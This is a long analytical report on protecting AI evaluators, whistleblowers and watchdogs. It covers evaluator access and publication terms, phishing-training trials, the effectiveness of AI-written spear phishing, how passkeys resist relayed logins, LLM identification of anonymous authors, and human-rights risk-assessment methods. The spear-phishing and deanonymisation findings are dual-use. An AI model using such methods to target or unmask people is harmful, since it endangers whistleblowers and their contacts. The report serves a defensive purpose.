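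Some of the pressure on METR did not come from the agreement. In a footnote, METR says it was "consciously aware" that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is a reason to trust the report more, but it also means that an evaluator can hold back without any request from the company, because it wants to be invited again.

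METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in the same summer, under stricter publication terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could study internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

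### Controls that also watch the evaluator

When a company supplies the laptop and keeps it on site, thieves can't steal it from the evaluator's office or hotel room. But a company can usually read whatever people write on a machine it administers, so it may be able to see an evaluator's doubts and suspicions before they become findings. Escorts and visitor records create the same problem for conversations because they show whom the evaluator met.

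OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors make this conflict explicit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, rules for discussions with employees and cooling-off periods. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of the magazine's account.

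OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Requesting more interviews helps assessors who already know whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to report a problem anonymously, especially weeks after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who says it was over his contact with METR. The assessors can at least make sure that employees know about the notification rule before they start talking.

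Reuters has reported that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because a researcher who tests one developer this year may well work for another next year. Complete access records can also protect the evaluator, since they might prove that it never opened the file containing a secret that later appeared in the press.

Google DeepMind has tried a technical way around one part of the conflict. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the evaluator could test a model while, in the words of three DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This stops a developer from learning which weaknesses the evaluator is looking for and fixing only those. It also makes it harder for the developer to notice someone using an evaluator's login to copy the model through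 a huge number of queries, which is why Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing query patterns. Limiting the number of queries would reduce that risk without revealing their content.

### Written rules and custody of evidence

Clear written rules on who may share what would protect employees as well as evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such rules, with opposite defaults. Anthropic lists what staff may not tell METR, while OpenAI lists who may share information. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

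A company can object to Anthropic's default because a list of secrets written in advance will miss some, such as newly invented techniques. An incomplete list of approved people is safer for the company, but it works badly for unexpected warnings, which come from people nobody thought to include. A possible compromise is to approve subjects instead of people, so that any employee could discuss a safety incident with an assessor while model designs stayed restricted. The rules should also name the permitted apps, since the dispute over Korbak was partly about Signal.

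Independent custody of evidence means that someone other than the company keeps a copy of the records behind a finding. METR could read the agents' records only in OpenAI's offices. It wrote up one anecdote in its report after leaving, and acknowledges in footnotes that it couldn't confirm two of the details. It also had to rely largely on OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete, although it tested this by sampling messages and found no sign that OpenAI had edited them.

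The company's objection is strong here, because a second copy gives spies a second target, probably a less secure one. The records may also contain trade secrets or customers' data, and a custodian could receive a subpoena for them. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. This makes sense as protection against theft, but it would leave an evaluator without evidence if the company later disputed a finding.

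An evaluator could instead keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, while the company keeps the files and promises to preserve them for a fixed period. An altered file would produce a different hash, so the evaluator could detect later edits without the hash revealing the contents. The hash would not show whether the company had left something out at the start, and it would be useless if the company deleted the file, although the deletion would look bad.

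### Publication rights and safe harbour

An evaluator's most important publication right may be the right to say that something is missing. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer's monitoring review. Transluce, another of the four assessors, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

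Companies object to publication because rivals can read whatever the public can, and because describing a security flaw before repairing it helps attackers. Delaying publication for a fixed period deals with the second problem. The first is harder to judge from outside. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of its agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The other passages probably would not have let anyone copy a model, but some might have revealed how OpenAI trained it. A neutral expert could settle such disagreements better than either side. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for disputes.

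Even an evaluator with good publication terms depends on the company to invite it back. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, partly addresses this. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, though they will presumably still choose the auditor.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test models in good faith. This legal safe harbour matters most to evaluators who use the public interface without an agreement and have little protection under whistleblower law. Hurel and colleagues propose liability waivers in evaluation contracts, along with a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

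The developer's objection to promising protection for good-faith testers is that criminals can send the same prompts. If the promise covered anyone who claimed to be doing research, people caught misusing a model could make that claim. Requiring researchers to register first would help the developer tell testers from criminals, but would also let it decide who counts as a researcher. A less intrusive option is to make protection depend on conduct, such as reporting flaws promptly and keeping only the data the test requires.

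A developer also can't waive other people's rights. If a model breaks into someone's website during a test, the owner isn't bound by the developer's safe harbour and may sue whoever ran the test. An evaluator that runs hacking tests therefore needs insurance as well as a safe harbour.

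## Experiments on phishing, login protection and anonymity

Evaluators, insiders and critics mostly get the same advice, which is to learn to recognise phishing emails, strengthen their logins, and leave their names off anything that could get them into trouble. Researchers have tested all three measures, but almost never on people who work in AI safety.

### Training people to recognise phishing

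The most careful test of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre that sent its staff simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,789 employees, whom the hospital had randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page with either text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

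The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The subject of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked a link about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked one about the vacation policy. Staff who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who were overdue for it.

For a ten-person nonprofit, an improvement of this size would change little. If an email fools 10% of people and each person decides independently, the chance that at least one of the ten clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If training cuts the individual rate to 8.3%, that chance falls to about 58%.

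This is partly because few employees paid attention to the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click in later rounds, but people who finish such exercises may already be more careful. The method also trains only people who click. About 10% of staff clicked on a typical email, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months, so most of those who eventually clicked had received no training in earlier rounds.

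In an earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. They also found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new campaigns quickly, with an acceptable amount of staff time. A small nonprofit has too few people to do this alone, but several nonprofits that share suspicious messages could get some of the same benefit.

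Companies that sell training report much larger gains. According to TechRadar's *Watch out — these are the phishing scams*, the security company Kaspersky says regular training cuts the share of people who fall for phishing from 60% to between 5% and 7%. The article mentions no control group, and without one a company can't tell whether its staff improved or the later emails were easier to spot. Black Hat's *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, the hospital trial researchers' conference slides, makes the same point: "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" Kaspersky's data on email topics may be more useful here. Emails with themes such as the launch of a new AI system drew clicks from 45% of recipients, and AI researchers often get genuine emails like that.

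The same slides recommend that employers stop punishing staff who click on phishing links. The threat of punishment gives an insider at an AI company who already fears the security team another reason to hide a mistake.

### Spear phishing written by AI

Most of the hospital's emails could have gone to anyone on its staff, whereas spear phishing uses facts about one person, which attackers used to spend time gathering. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024) described an AI tool that gathered public information about 101 volunteers and wrote to them. In the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the AI's emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, while control emails got 12%. With only about 25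 people in each group, a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Personalised AI-written emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with about 4% for generic emails. Each personalised email cost about three cents, so an attacker could write individually to 5,000 people for about $150.

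The study describes this as almost tripling the click rate, which probably overstates the effect. The researchers sent only generic emails to employees they found nothing about online, and these employees were less likely to click than their colleagues. About 600 employees with a public profile also received generic emails, and their click rates averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups. The fairer comparison is therefore 10% with 6%, though this is also rough because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

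Employees with the most information online were the least likely to click on the personalised emails, at 6.3% compared with more than 12% for the others. This is weak evidence that well-known researchers are safer, because the study used small AI models, run locally, that tended to write vaguer emails when they had a lot of material. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

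In a Brigham Young University study, reported in KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, participants could tell whether a person or an AI had written a message only 52% of the time, about chance level. Messages that mentioned a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to get a click as messages from a generic organisation.

| Study | Recipients | Personalised, by AI | Personalised, by people | Control or generic |
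|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff, warned in advance | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% to 4.1% |
| KSL, on the Brigham Young study | Number not given | 28% | 21% | Not given |

The studies give conflicting results on whether AI writes better phishing emails than people do. In the German test, the human author, a senior security researcher, spent seven minutes on each email, and only 100 people received them. The AI had about 45 seconds per email. The results also depend on who receives the emails and how much warning they have had, so comparing the 54% in one row with the 10% in another makes little sense. In both studies that included control or generic emails, AI-personalised emails worked better than those, and the models used were weaker than the best ones now available.

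*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured people's opinions of emails rather than whether they clicked. Participants found AI-written emails more realistic than a set of existing phishing emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they were of it. These ratings are weak evidence of what people would do with the emails when they were busy.

Even a real click on a phishing link is only the first step of an attack. If the link leads to a fake login page, the attacker still has to get past whatever protects the account.

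### How often login protections stopped attackers

Google's *New research* (2019) reports the results of a year-long study with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. A code sent by text message stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 90% of targeted attacks. Questions such as where the user last logged in stopped as little as 10% of phishing, because attackers can put the same question on a fake page.

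No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. A security key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. Google doesn't give the number of these users, and people who buy a security key are probably more careful than average, so the result is convincing mainly because there is a technical reason to expect it.

The targeted attackers included hack-for-hire groups that charged about $750 to break into one account. If the first email failed, they kept trying for more than a month. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk. The figures are seven years old, and attackers have since become better at relaying codes, so text codes and phone prompts may well protect accounts less well today.

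### Why a passkey refuses a relayed login

One-time codes don't stop a relayed login, because the service can use a code to check that the user has the right phone but not which page they typed it into. TA419, the group that impersonated an Anthropic employee, only had to pass its victims' codes to Microsoft before they expired.

A passkey includes the website's address in the login itself. Security keys use the same principle, and a passkey can be stored on one, or on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. It works like this:

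1. When the user creates a passkey, the device makes a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The device files the passkey under the website's address.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser looks at the address of the page that is asking, and offers only passkeys filed under that address.
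4. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device then uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

An attacker's server could request a genuine challenge from Microsoft and pass it to a fake page. At step 3, the browser would find no passkey to offer for the fake page's address. If the fake page asked for the Microsoft passkey by name, the browser would refuse because the addresses don't match. Even if the victim had created a passkey on the fake site, Microsoft would reject the signature because it came from the wrong key and contained the wrong address.

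This protection works even if the victim notices nothing. TA419's fake window had a false address drawn inside it that could deceive a careful reader, but the browser uses the page's real address. That is a large advantage over training, which depends on someone being alert every time.

### What passkeys leave open

The simplest way for an attacker to get around a passkey is to persuade the victim to log in another way. Many accounts with a passkey still accept a password and a text code, so a fake page can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for those instead. The account is no safer than its weakest login method. People at high risk should remove the weaker methods where the service allows it, or join a scheme that does this for them, such as Google's Advanced Protection Program, which the company recommends to journalists and activists.

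An attacker can bypass a passkey through account recovery, either by persuading a help desk to reset the account or by controlling the victim's recovery email or phone number. Many passkeys also sync between a user's devices through an Apple, Google or password-manager account, so that account needs equally strong protection. A passkey on a physical security key normally stays there, which makes it safer but easier to lose.

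Passkeys also don't protect an account after login. Malware on the victim's computer can still copy the session cookie or read emails on the screen. A passkey wouldn't have stopped the hackers who asked journalists to approve an outside app, because that request went through the genuine login page. Passkeys also don't stop an employer from reading a work account it runs.

Strict login protection can also lock out an account's owner. In an experiment by Google, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to confirm a login, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. Someone who has removed every fallback and loses their only security key could lose the account for good. Buying two keys and keeping one somewhere else solves most of this problem. An insider should pay for both, since an employer can ask for its own equipment back on the day it dismisses someone.

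### Identifying people by what they write

Leaving one's name off a text used to be reasonable protection against everyone except a determined investigator. Two 2026 studies suggest that AI has greatly reduced the work needed to identify an anonymous author. The important measures are recall, the share of all the people in a test whom the AI correctly identifies, and precision, the share of the names it gives that are correct.

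Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

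They also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details about the participants. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine and named two others wrongly. These participants had no reason to think that describing their work would reveal who they were.

The more someone posts under a pseudonym, the more they reveal about themselves. In a separate test on film discussions, Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of comments by the same Reddit user. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

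People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so recall would probably be lower for careful whistleblowers. The researchers argue that precision should fall less, because an AI that can recognize when to give no answer should not guess more often about other people.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the more worrying study for AI researchers. It tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of suspects. The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The conference's programme co-chair ran this test personally so that none of the other researchers saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named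 the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

The same model identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. For comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, the figure was 69%. On recent public texts, the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time.

Whether a model can identify someone from their writing depends mostly on how much of it the model has probably seen. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as well known to it, and none by people it rated as unknown. A safety researcher with many papers and blog posts is therefore at much greater risk of being identified than a new engineer who has never published. Deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, which were already trained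 on them.

Rewriting a text with AI only partly hid its author. On a smaller set of private reviews, it cut the models' success rate at identifying authors from about 41% to 15%, but on Reddit comments it cut one model's rate only from 17% to 10%. Writers familiar to a model remained easy to identify. The models seldom refused to name an author, although Fable 5.2 refused far more often in Anthropic's coding tool than when the researchers queried it directly.

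### What this means for anonymous reports and open letters

An employee who writes an anonymous report to a company may be easier to identify than the people in these studies. The company holds years of each employee's messages and documents, and its access logs may already have narrowed the suspects to a few dozen. Neither study tested this, but Lermen and colleagues found that matching works better with fewer candidates. At 90% precision, they matched 68% of people when there were 1,000 possible accounts and 55% when there were 89,000. A large developer's anonymous reporting channel under SB 53 doesn't prevent this kind of identification, because the company receives the text.

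Identifying authors by their writing also puts innocent people at risk. A model can't name an author it has no information about, so if it answers at all, it is likely to name someone better known who writes about the same subject. A junior employee's complaint about a skipped safety test could therefore put a prominent safety researcher under suspicion. In the tests, Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. But about one in eight of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence was wrong, which is far too high an error rate to justify dismissing anyone.

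Someone could also forge a report by imitating an employee's writing. Desai and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, imitate Reddit users. For users the model knew and could already recognise, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real person 45% of the time. The study did not test whether human readers would make the same mistake, but a text that sounds like a particular employee is not good evidence that the employee wrote it.

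The best protection is to limit who sees the whistleblower's original words. A whistleblower can describe the problem to a lawyer or a support group and let them write the report. A journalist can paraphrase a source instead of quoting long passages. Reports should not cite the author's own papers, since Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the rest. Using an online AI service to disguise the text gives another company a copy of the draft that might be subpoenaed.

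Anonymous signatories of an open letter are harder to identify than the person who drafted it or anyone who adds a personal statement, because they haven't contributed any writing. The main danger for them is that someone finds the list of names. Having several people edit the text might make the drafter harder to identify, though neither study tested this.

### How well the experiments fit AI safety researchers

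These studies covered hospital staff, university employees and ordinary account holders, who differ from a few hundred people individually chosen by an intelligence service. In the hospital trial, each employee received one email a month, and the same email went to thousands of people. TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people about their own field and waited for a reply before sending a link. Click rates from the trials are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how often such an attacker would succeed, although AI safety researchers may also be more suspicious than hospital staff.

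Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, and the effect they found was a third of that size. There may not be enough AI safety researchers in the world to fill one such group, so nobody is likely to run the ideal experiment on them.

The anonymity research fits safety staff better. The ICML reviewers were machine-learning researchers, as many safety staff are, and their reviews resemble the technical memos that a whistleblower might write. A frightened employee might disguise their writing style, which the reviewers were not trying to do, but an employer would have more of that employee's writing to compare.

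The case for passkeys depends least on who took part in the tests, because a browser compares a site's address with the one registered for the passkey in the same way for a nurse and an AI researcher. But attackers respond differently. A criminal who charges $750 may give up and move to an easier account, while an intelligence service that wants one particular person's messages can try their phone, their colleagues or the company that hosts their email.

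## Civil society methods of threat assessment applied to AI researchers

Human rights and digital-rights groups have developed methods that help people assess for themselves which threats they should worry about most. Experiments can show that a passkey defeats a fake login page, but they can't establish whether a particular researcher should worry more about fake login pages or subpoenas. The groups designed these methods for activists, journalists and small charities, so some parts suit AI researchers better than others.

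### EFF's six questions

The simplest method is the security plan from EFF, which turns the parts of a threat model into written answers to six questions:

1. What do I want to protect? The answer is a list of data, with where each item is, who can get at it and what stops everyone else.
2. Who might want it? The answer is a list of people and organisations.
3. How bad would it be if they got it? For each adversary, the person notes what that adversary might do with the data.
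4. How likely is that? The person decides which threats to take seriously and which are too rare, too harmless or too hard to combat.
5. How much trouble am I willing to take? The person lists the available protections and any limits of money, skill or social life.
6. Who are my allies? The person agrees with them what information to trust each other with.

An employee can find a weakness just by answering the first question. For example, they might write that a draft report is on their home computer, that the computer copies its files to a family cloud account, and that three relatives know the password.

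EFF's newer one-page version, revised in July 2025, puts likelihood before consequences. The older order, with consequences first, is safer for a whistleblower, because someone who starts with likelihood may dismiss a rare threat without considering that its harm would be permanent. EFF notes that many people find some threats unacceptable however unlikely they are.

The finished plan is also sensitive. EFF suggests that some people may want to destroy their list of adversaries after planning. For an AI company employee, the list of allies is probably more dangerous because it names the people who would help with a disclosure. That list should never be on a work device. Destroying it may be unlawful once a lawsuit looks likely, so it is better to write down as little as possible or plan aloud with a lawyer.

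### The defenders' formula

EFF leaves people to rank their risks by judgement. Human rights defenders, who work peacefully for the rights of others, break each risk into parts with a formula:

**Risk = (threats × vulnerabilities) ÷ capacities**

The formula in Protection International's *New Protection Manual for Human Rights Defenders* (2009) comes from earlier security guidance for aid agencies. A threat is the possibility that someone will deliberately harm a person or their property. Vulnerabilities are circumstances that make an attack easier or more damaging, such as working alone. Capacities are resources that help a person stay safe, such as legal training or a network of colleagues.

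Defenders apply the formula to one risk at a time, listing their vulnerabilities, the capacities they have and the capacities they still need. *Workbook on Security* (Rimmer, 2011), a guide for the nonprofit Front Line Defenders, gives the example of an African defender who fears arrest and abduction. He has briefed a lawyer in case of arrest, but needs to memorise the lawyer's number because the police may take his phone. The lawyer would be little use in an abduction, so for that risk he plans to get a guard dog and call a colleague twice a day.

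The guides differ on what counts as a threat. Rimmer limits the term to a recent or immediate sign that someone intends harm, and treats a community's long-standing hostility as a vulnerability. By that definition, a request to unlock a phone is a threat, but a company's permanent leak-detection system is a vulnerability. Protection International's *Redefining the Risk Approach* (2021), a set of principles that more than 65 defenders and experts agreed on, warns that risk can exist without any recent threat, because some attackers give no warning. This broader view suits AI researchers better, since intelligence services rarely give warning.

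Rimmer adds a grid that rates each risk from 1 to 5 for probability and for impact. Minor risks call for normal precautions. More serious ones need a plan to make them less likely, and the worst also need a plan for what to do if they happen. In the workbook's main example, a gay rights activist raises his estimate of the probability of assault and murder from medium to high after the murder of a prominent colleague. Front Line Defenders' *Analysing Risk*, a lesson plan for trainers, recommends the formula for individuals and the grid for organisations, though either can use both.

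The formula is not suited to literal calculation. One defender asked Rimmer whether two threats, five vulnerabilities and ten capacities gave a risk of 2 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1, which would be very low. Rimmer replied that it "could be dangerous to reduce it to numbers in this way". Counting items would also mean that adding ten minor capacities to the original ten halved the calculated risk, even if one of the threats was a death threat.

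Protection International has complained that some government protection schemes give defenders a risk level based on "arbitrary figures calculated within spreadsheets" and use it to decide whether to act. In its 2021 principles, it says there is no proven scientific basis for calculating such a risk. Ratings can still be useful to people who make their own, because they can see which assumption puts one risk above another.

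### The SAFETAG audit

SAFETAG, a project of the media-support nonprofit Internews, is a security audit for small and medium-sized human rights groups, mainly in developing countries. An auditor studies the organisation, scans its systems for weaknesses, inspects devices and interviews staff. Content as Code's *Process Mapping and Risk Modeling* describes a step in which staff identify their organisation's essential work and what would happen if someone interrupted or exposed it. They then build a risk grid themselves, so that they will take more interest in fixing the problems it shows.

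SAFETAG's *Risk Assessment & Analysis* uses the same three factors as the defenders' formula and adds *barriers*, the limits on what an organisation can do. For example, a budget might cover a smoke detector or a fire extinguisher but not both. Auditors choose which activities to complete from a library.

The best evidence on these audits is Internews' *Assessing the performance, success and impact of the SAFETAG audits* (2023), an evaluation by the consultancy Purpose+Motion. The evaluators read 41 audit reports, interviewed 22 people and surveyed 12 auditors and ten audited organisations. Eight of the ten organisations called their audit successful or very successful. On average, respondents estimated that organisations carried out 40 to 60% of the recommendations. The evaluators saw little direct evidence of these changes, since most of the data came from people describing their own work.

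Most audits took less than a month, and more than a third took less than a week. The most common findings were basic ones, such as missing security policies and poor passwords, which each came up 26 times. Phishing came up 11 times and surveillance twice. Only one auditor in five regularly used the activity for responding to advanced threats, and a quarter never used it. An ordinary SAFETAG audit may therefore greatly improve a nonprofit's passwords but offer much less protection against an attacker like TA419.

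Audits can also cause harm. The auditor's findings frightened some staff, and one organisation waited from October 2022 to May 2023 for its recommendations, by which time its enthusiasm for making changes had presumably faded.

### Ten risk factors

Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed 85 papers, most of them from computing conferences between 2016 and 2020, on people who face unusually high digital risk. They found ten circumstances that raise the risk across 31 categories of people. The categories do not include whistleblowers or AI researchers, but most of the circumstances have a counterpart around AI companies. The examples in the right-hand column below are not from the review.

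| Risk factor | Example from the review | Counterpart around AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or political | Activists in Sudan, where the government cut off mobile data | A foreign researcher who could lose a visa |
| Oppression or stigmatisation | Transgender people facing online abuse | A critic whom harassers also attack for their identity |
| Social expectations and norms | Women expected to share devices with relatives | Staff who follow office habits that a written policy forbids |
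| Relationship with the attacker | People whose abusive partners can open their phones | An employee whose laptop the company controls |
| Reliance on a third party | Older people whose carers know their passwords | An employee who needs the company's security team |
| Access to other at-risk users | Journalists attacked for their sources | A support group that knows several insiders |
| Prominence | National politicians | A well-known signatory of an open letter |
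| Limited time or resources | Campaign staff working towards election day | An evaluator with six weeks to test a model |
| Unmet accessibility needs | Refugees who struggle to spot scam calls in English | A researcher handling legal letters in a second language |
| Access to a sensitive resource | Emergency room staff with patient records | An employee who knows unpublished techniques |

The factors can reinforce each other. Attackers are more likely to single out a prominent person, and a shortage of time or money makes every other problem harder to deal with. The head of a small watchdog who becomes well known has both problems.

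The review is better for finding vulnerabilities than for rating them, because it does not measure how much each factor adds to a person's risk. Most of the research concerns Western countries, especially the United States. Warford and colleagues also warn that a link between a group and a factor may be missing from their review because nobody has studied it.

### Three invented people

The following example rates threats, vulnerabilities and capacities from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Each fact counts only once because, for example, counting a passkey as both a higher capacity and a lower vulnerability would exaggerate its effect.

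The employee is a safety researcher preparing to tell California's attorney general that the company ignored its own safety framework. The company investigates leaks, so the threat is 4. Few people have opened the relevant files, so the vulnerability is also 4. A lawyer will write the report but can't change the access logs, so capacity is 2. The employee also worries that a spy will break into their personal email account. AI company staff have already received phishing emails, so the threat is 4, but a passkey and a helpful security team raise capacity to 4.

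The evaluator works for a ten-person nonprofit and has inside access to a developer. The evaluator's notes would interest a spy, although there is no public case of a spy entering a company through an evaluator. The developer might also end the access after an unwelcome finding. That threat is rated only 3 because ending the access would attract criticism, but the evaluator can't do the work without the developer's invitation.

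The third person runs a two-person watchdog that has criticised the same developer. One mailbox holds years of messages from former employees. There is no lawsuit at present. The watchdog has a friendly lawyer but no insurance. Strangers often send it tips, so its staff can't ignore unexpected emails.

| Person | Risk | Threat | Vulnerability | Capacity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The company identifies the author of the report | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
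| Watchdog head | A subpoena demands messages with sources | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Watchdog head | Phishing opens the mailbox | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Evaluator | The developer ends access | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Evaluator | A spy steals the login or notes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Employee | A spy opens the personal email account | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The order changes if the developer becomes involved in a lawsuit and starts subpoenaing its critics. The watchdog's threat rating for a subpoena rises from 3 to 5, and the subpoena risk score rises to 5 × 5 ÷ 2 = 12.5, the highest in the table. If a law firm then agrees to represent the watchdog for free, the watchdog's capacity rises from 2 to 4 and the score falls to 6.25, just above its phishing risk. With the law firm and no lawsuit, the score would be 3.75, and the watchdog should work on its login protection first.

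Protection International warns against trying to reduce an immediate threat by building capacities, because capacities take time to build. In its example, a small group receives a death threat from a landowner. New locks won't help much, and the members may need to leave for a while. A watchdog that waits for a subpoena before looking for a lawyer has a similar problem, since it usually has only two weeks to object.

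The scores rank risks but are not probabilities. The employee's score of 8 does not mean an 8% or an 80% chance of exposure, or that exposure is twice as likely as the evaluator's loss of a login, which scores 4. Small gaps between scores mean nothing. If the five ratings stood for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, which would be equally reasonable, the employee's top risk (8 × 8 ÷ 2 = 32) would tie with the watchdog's subpoena (4 × 16 ÷ 2 = 32).

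The formula also gives little weight to consequences. An employee with savings and one whose visa depends on the job could both score 8 for exposure, though losing the job would hurt the second employee far more. Rimmer's grid is useful because it rates impact separately.

### What carries over

AI researchers face almost the same tailored phishing as civil society groups. The emails that attackers sent to Tibetan groups and to AI policy experts were similar enough to score on the same scale, the Targeted Threat Index. So civil society's ways of checking strangers should work for AI researchers too. Some activists in Warford and colleagues' review added new people to sensitive chats only after meeting them in person or after someone both sides trusted had vouched for them. AI researchers could make the same checks before joining a private group about safety at their companies.

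Legal harassment is another threat that human rights defenders and AI critics share. The 2021 principles count misuse of the justice system as a form of attack, alongside violence and smears. Rimmer mentions governments that burden groups with demands for detailed financial information, which resembles OpenAI's request for Encode's list of funders. Defenders usually rely on a lawyer who already knows the case, and this would help an AI critic just as much. An employee should also keep the lawyer's number somewhere other than a work phone, which the company can take back when it dismisses them.

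AI nonprofits with few staff and little money can use SAFETAG's approach of fixing the easiest problems first. The shortest audits in the Internews evaluation consisted of a two- or three-hour call with managers and a report of one or two pages, which even a two-person watchdog could manage. Audits worked best when managers took part, as they almost certainly would in an organisation that small. Paying for follow-up may be harder. All the auditors surveyed thought follow-up was important, but some projects paid only for the audit.

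The lesson from civil society that AI groups are most likely to underrate is that their work can endanger their contacts. Protection International wants a risk analysis to include relatives and close associates who might suffer for a human rights defender's work. An AI watchdog's assessment should likewise include the former employees who have corresponded with it. Some of them may face greater danger than the watchdog's own staff, and they can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about.

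### Where the methods break down

These methods suit a watchdog organisation well but an AI company employee badly. A SAFETAG auditor expects to inspect devices with the organisation's consent, but an employee can't invite an outsider to examine a work laptop. In the Internews evaluation, 95% of respondents called management's participation important or very important, and some auditors refused to work without it. An employee preparing a report about management can't meet that condition.

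The nearest parallel to an employer in Warford and colleagues' review is an abusive partner, who may have access to the victim's devices, authority over the victim and detailed knowledge of their life. An employer has all three. The comparison is only about access, since most of an employer's powers are lawful and an employee can resign. Some trafficking survivors in the review abandoned their devices, but an employee who suddenly stopped using a work laptop would attract attention. It makes more sense to use the laptop normally for work and never for anything connected with whistleblowing.

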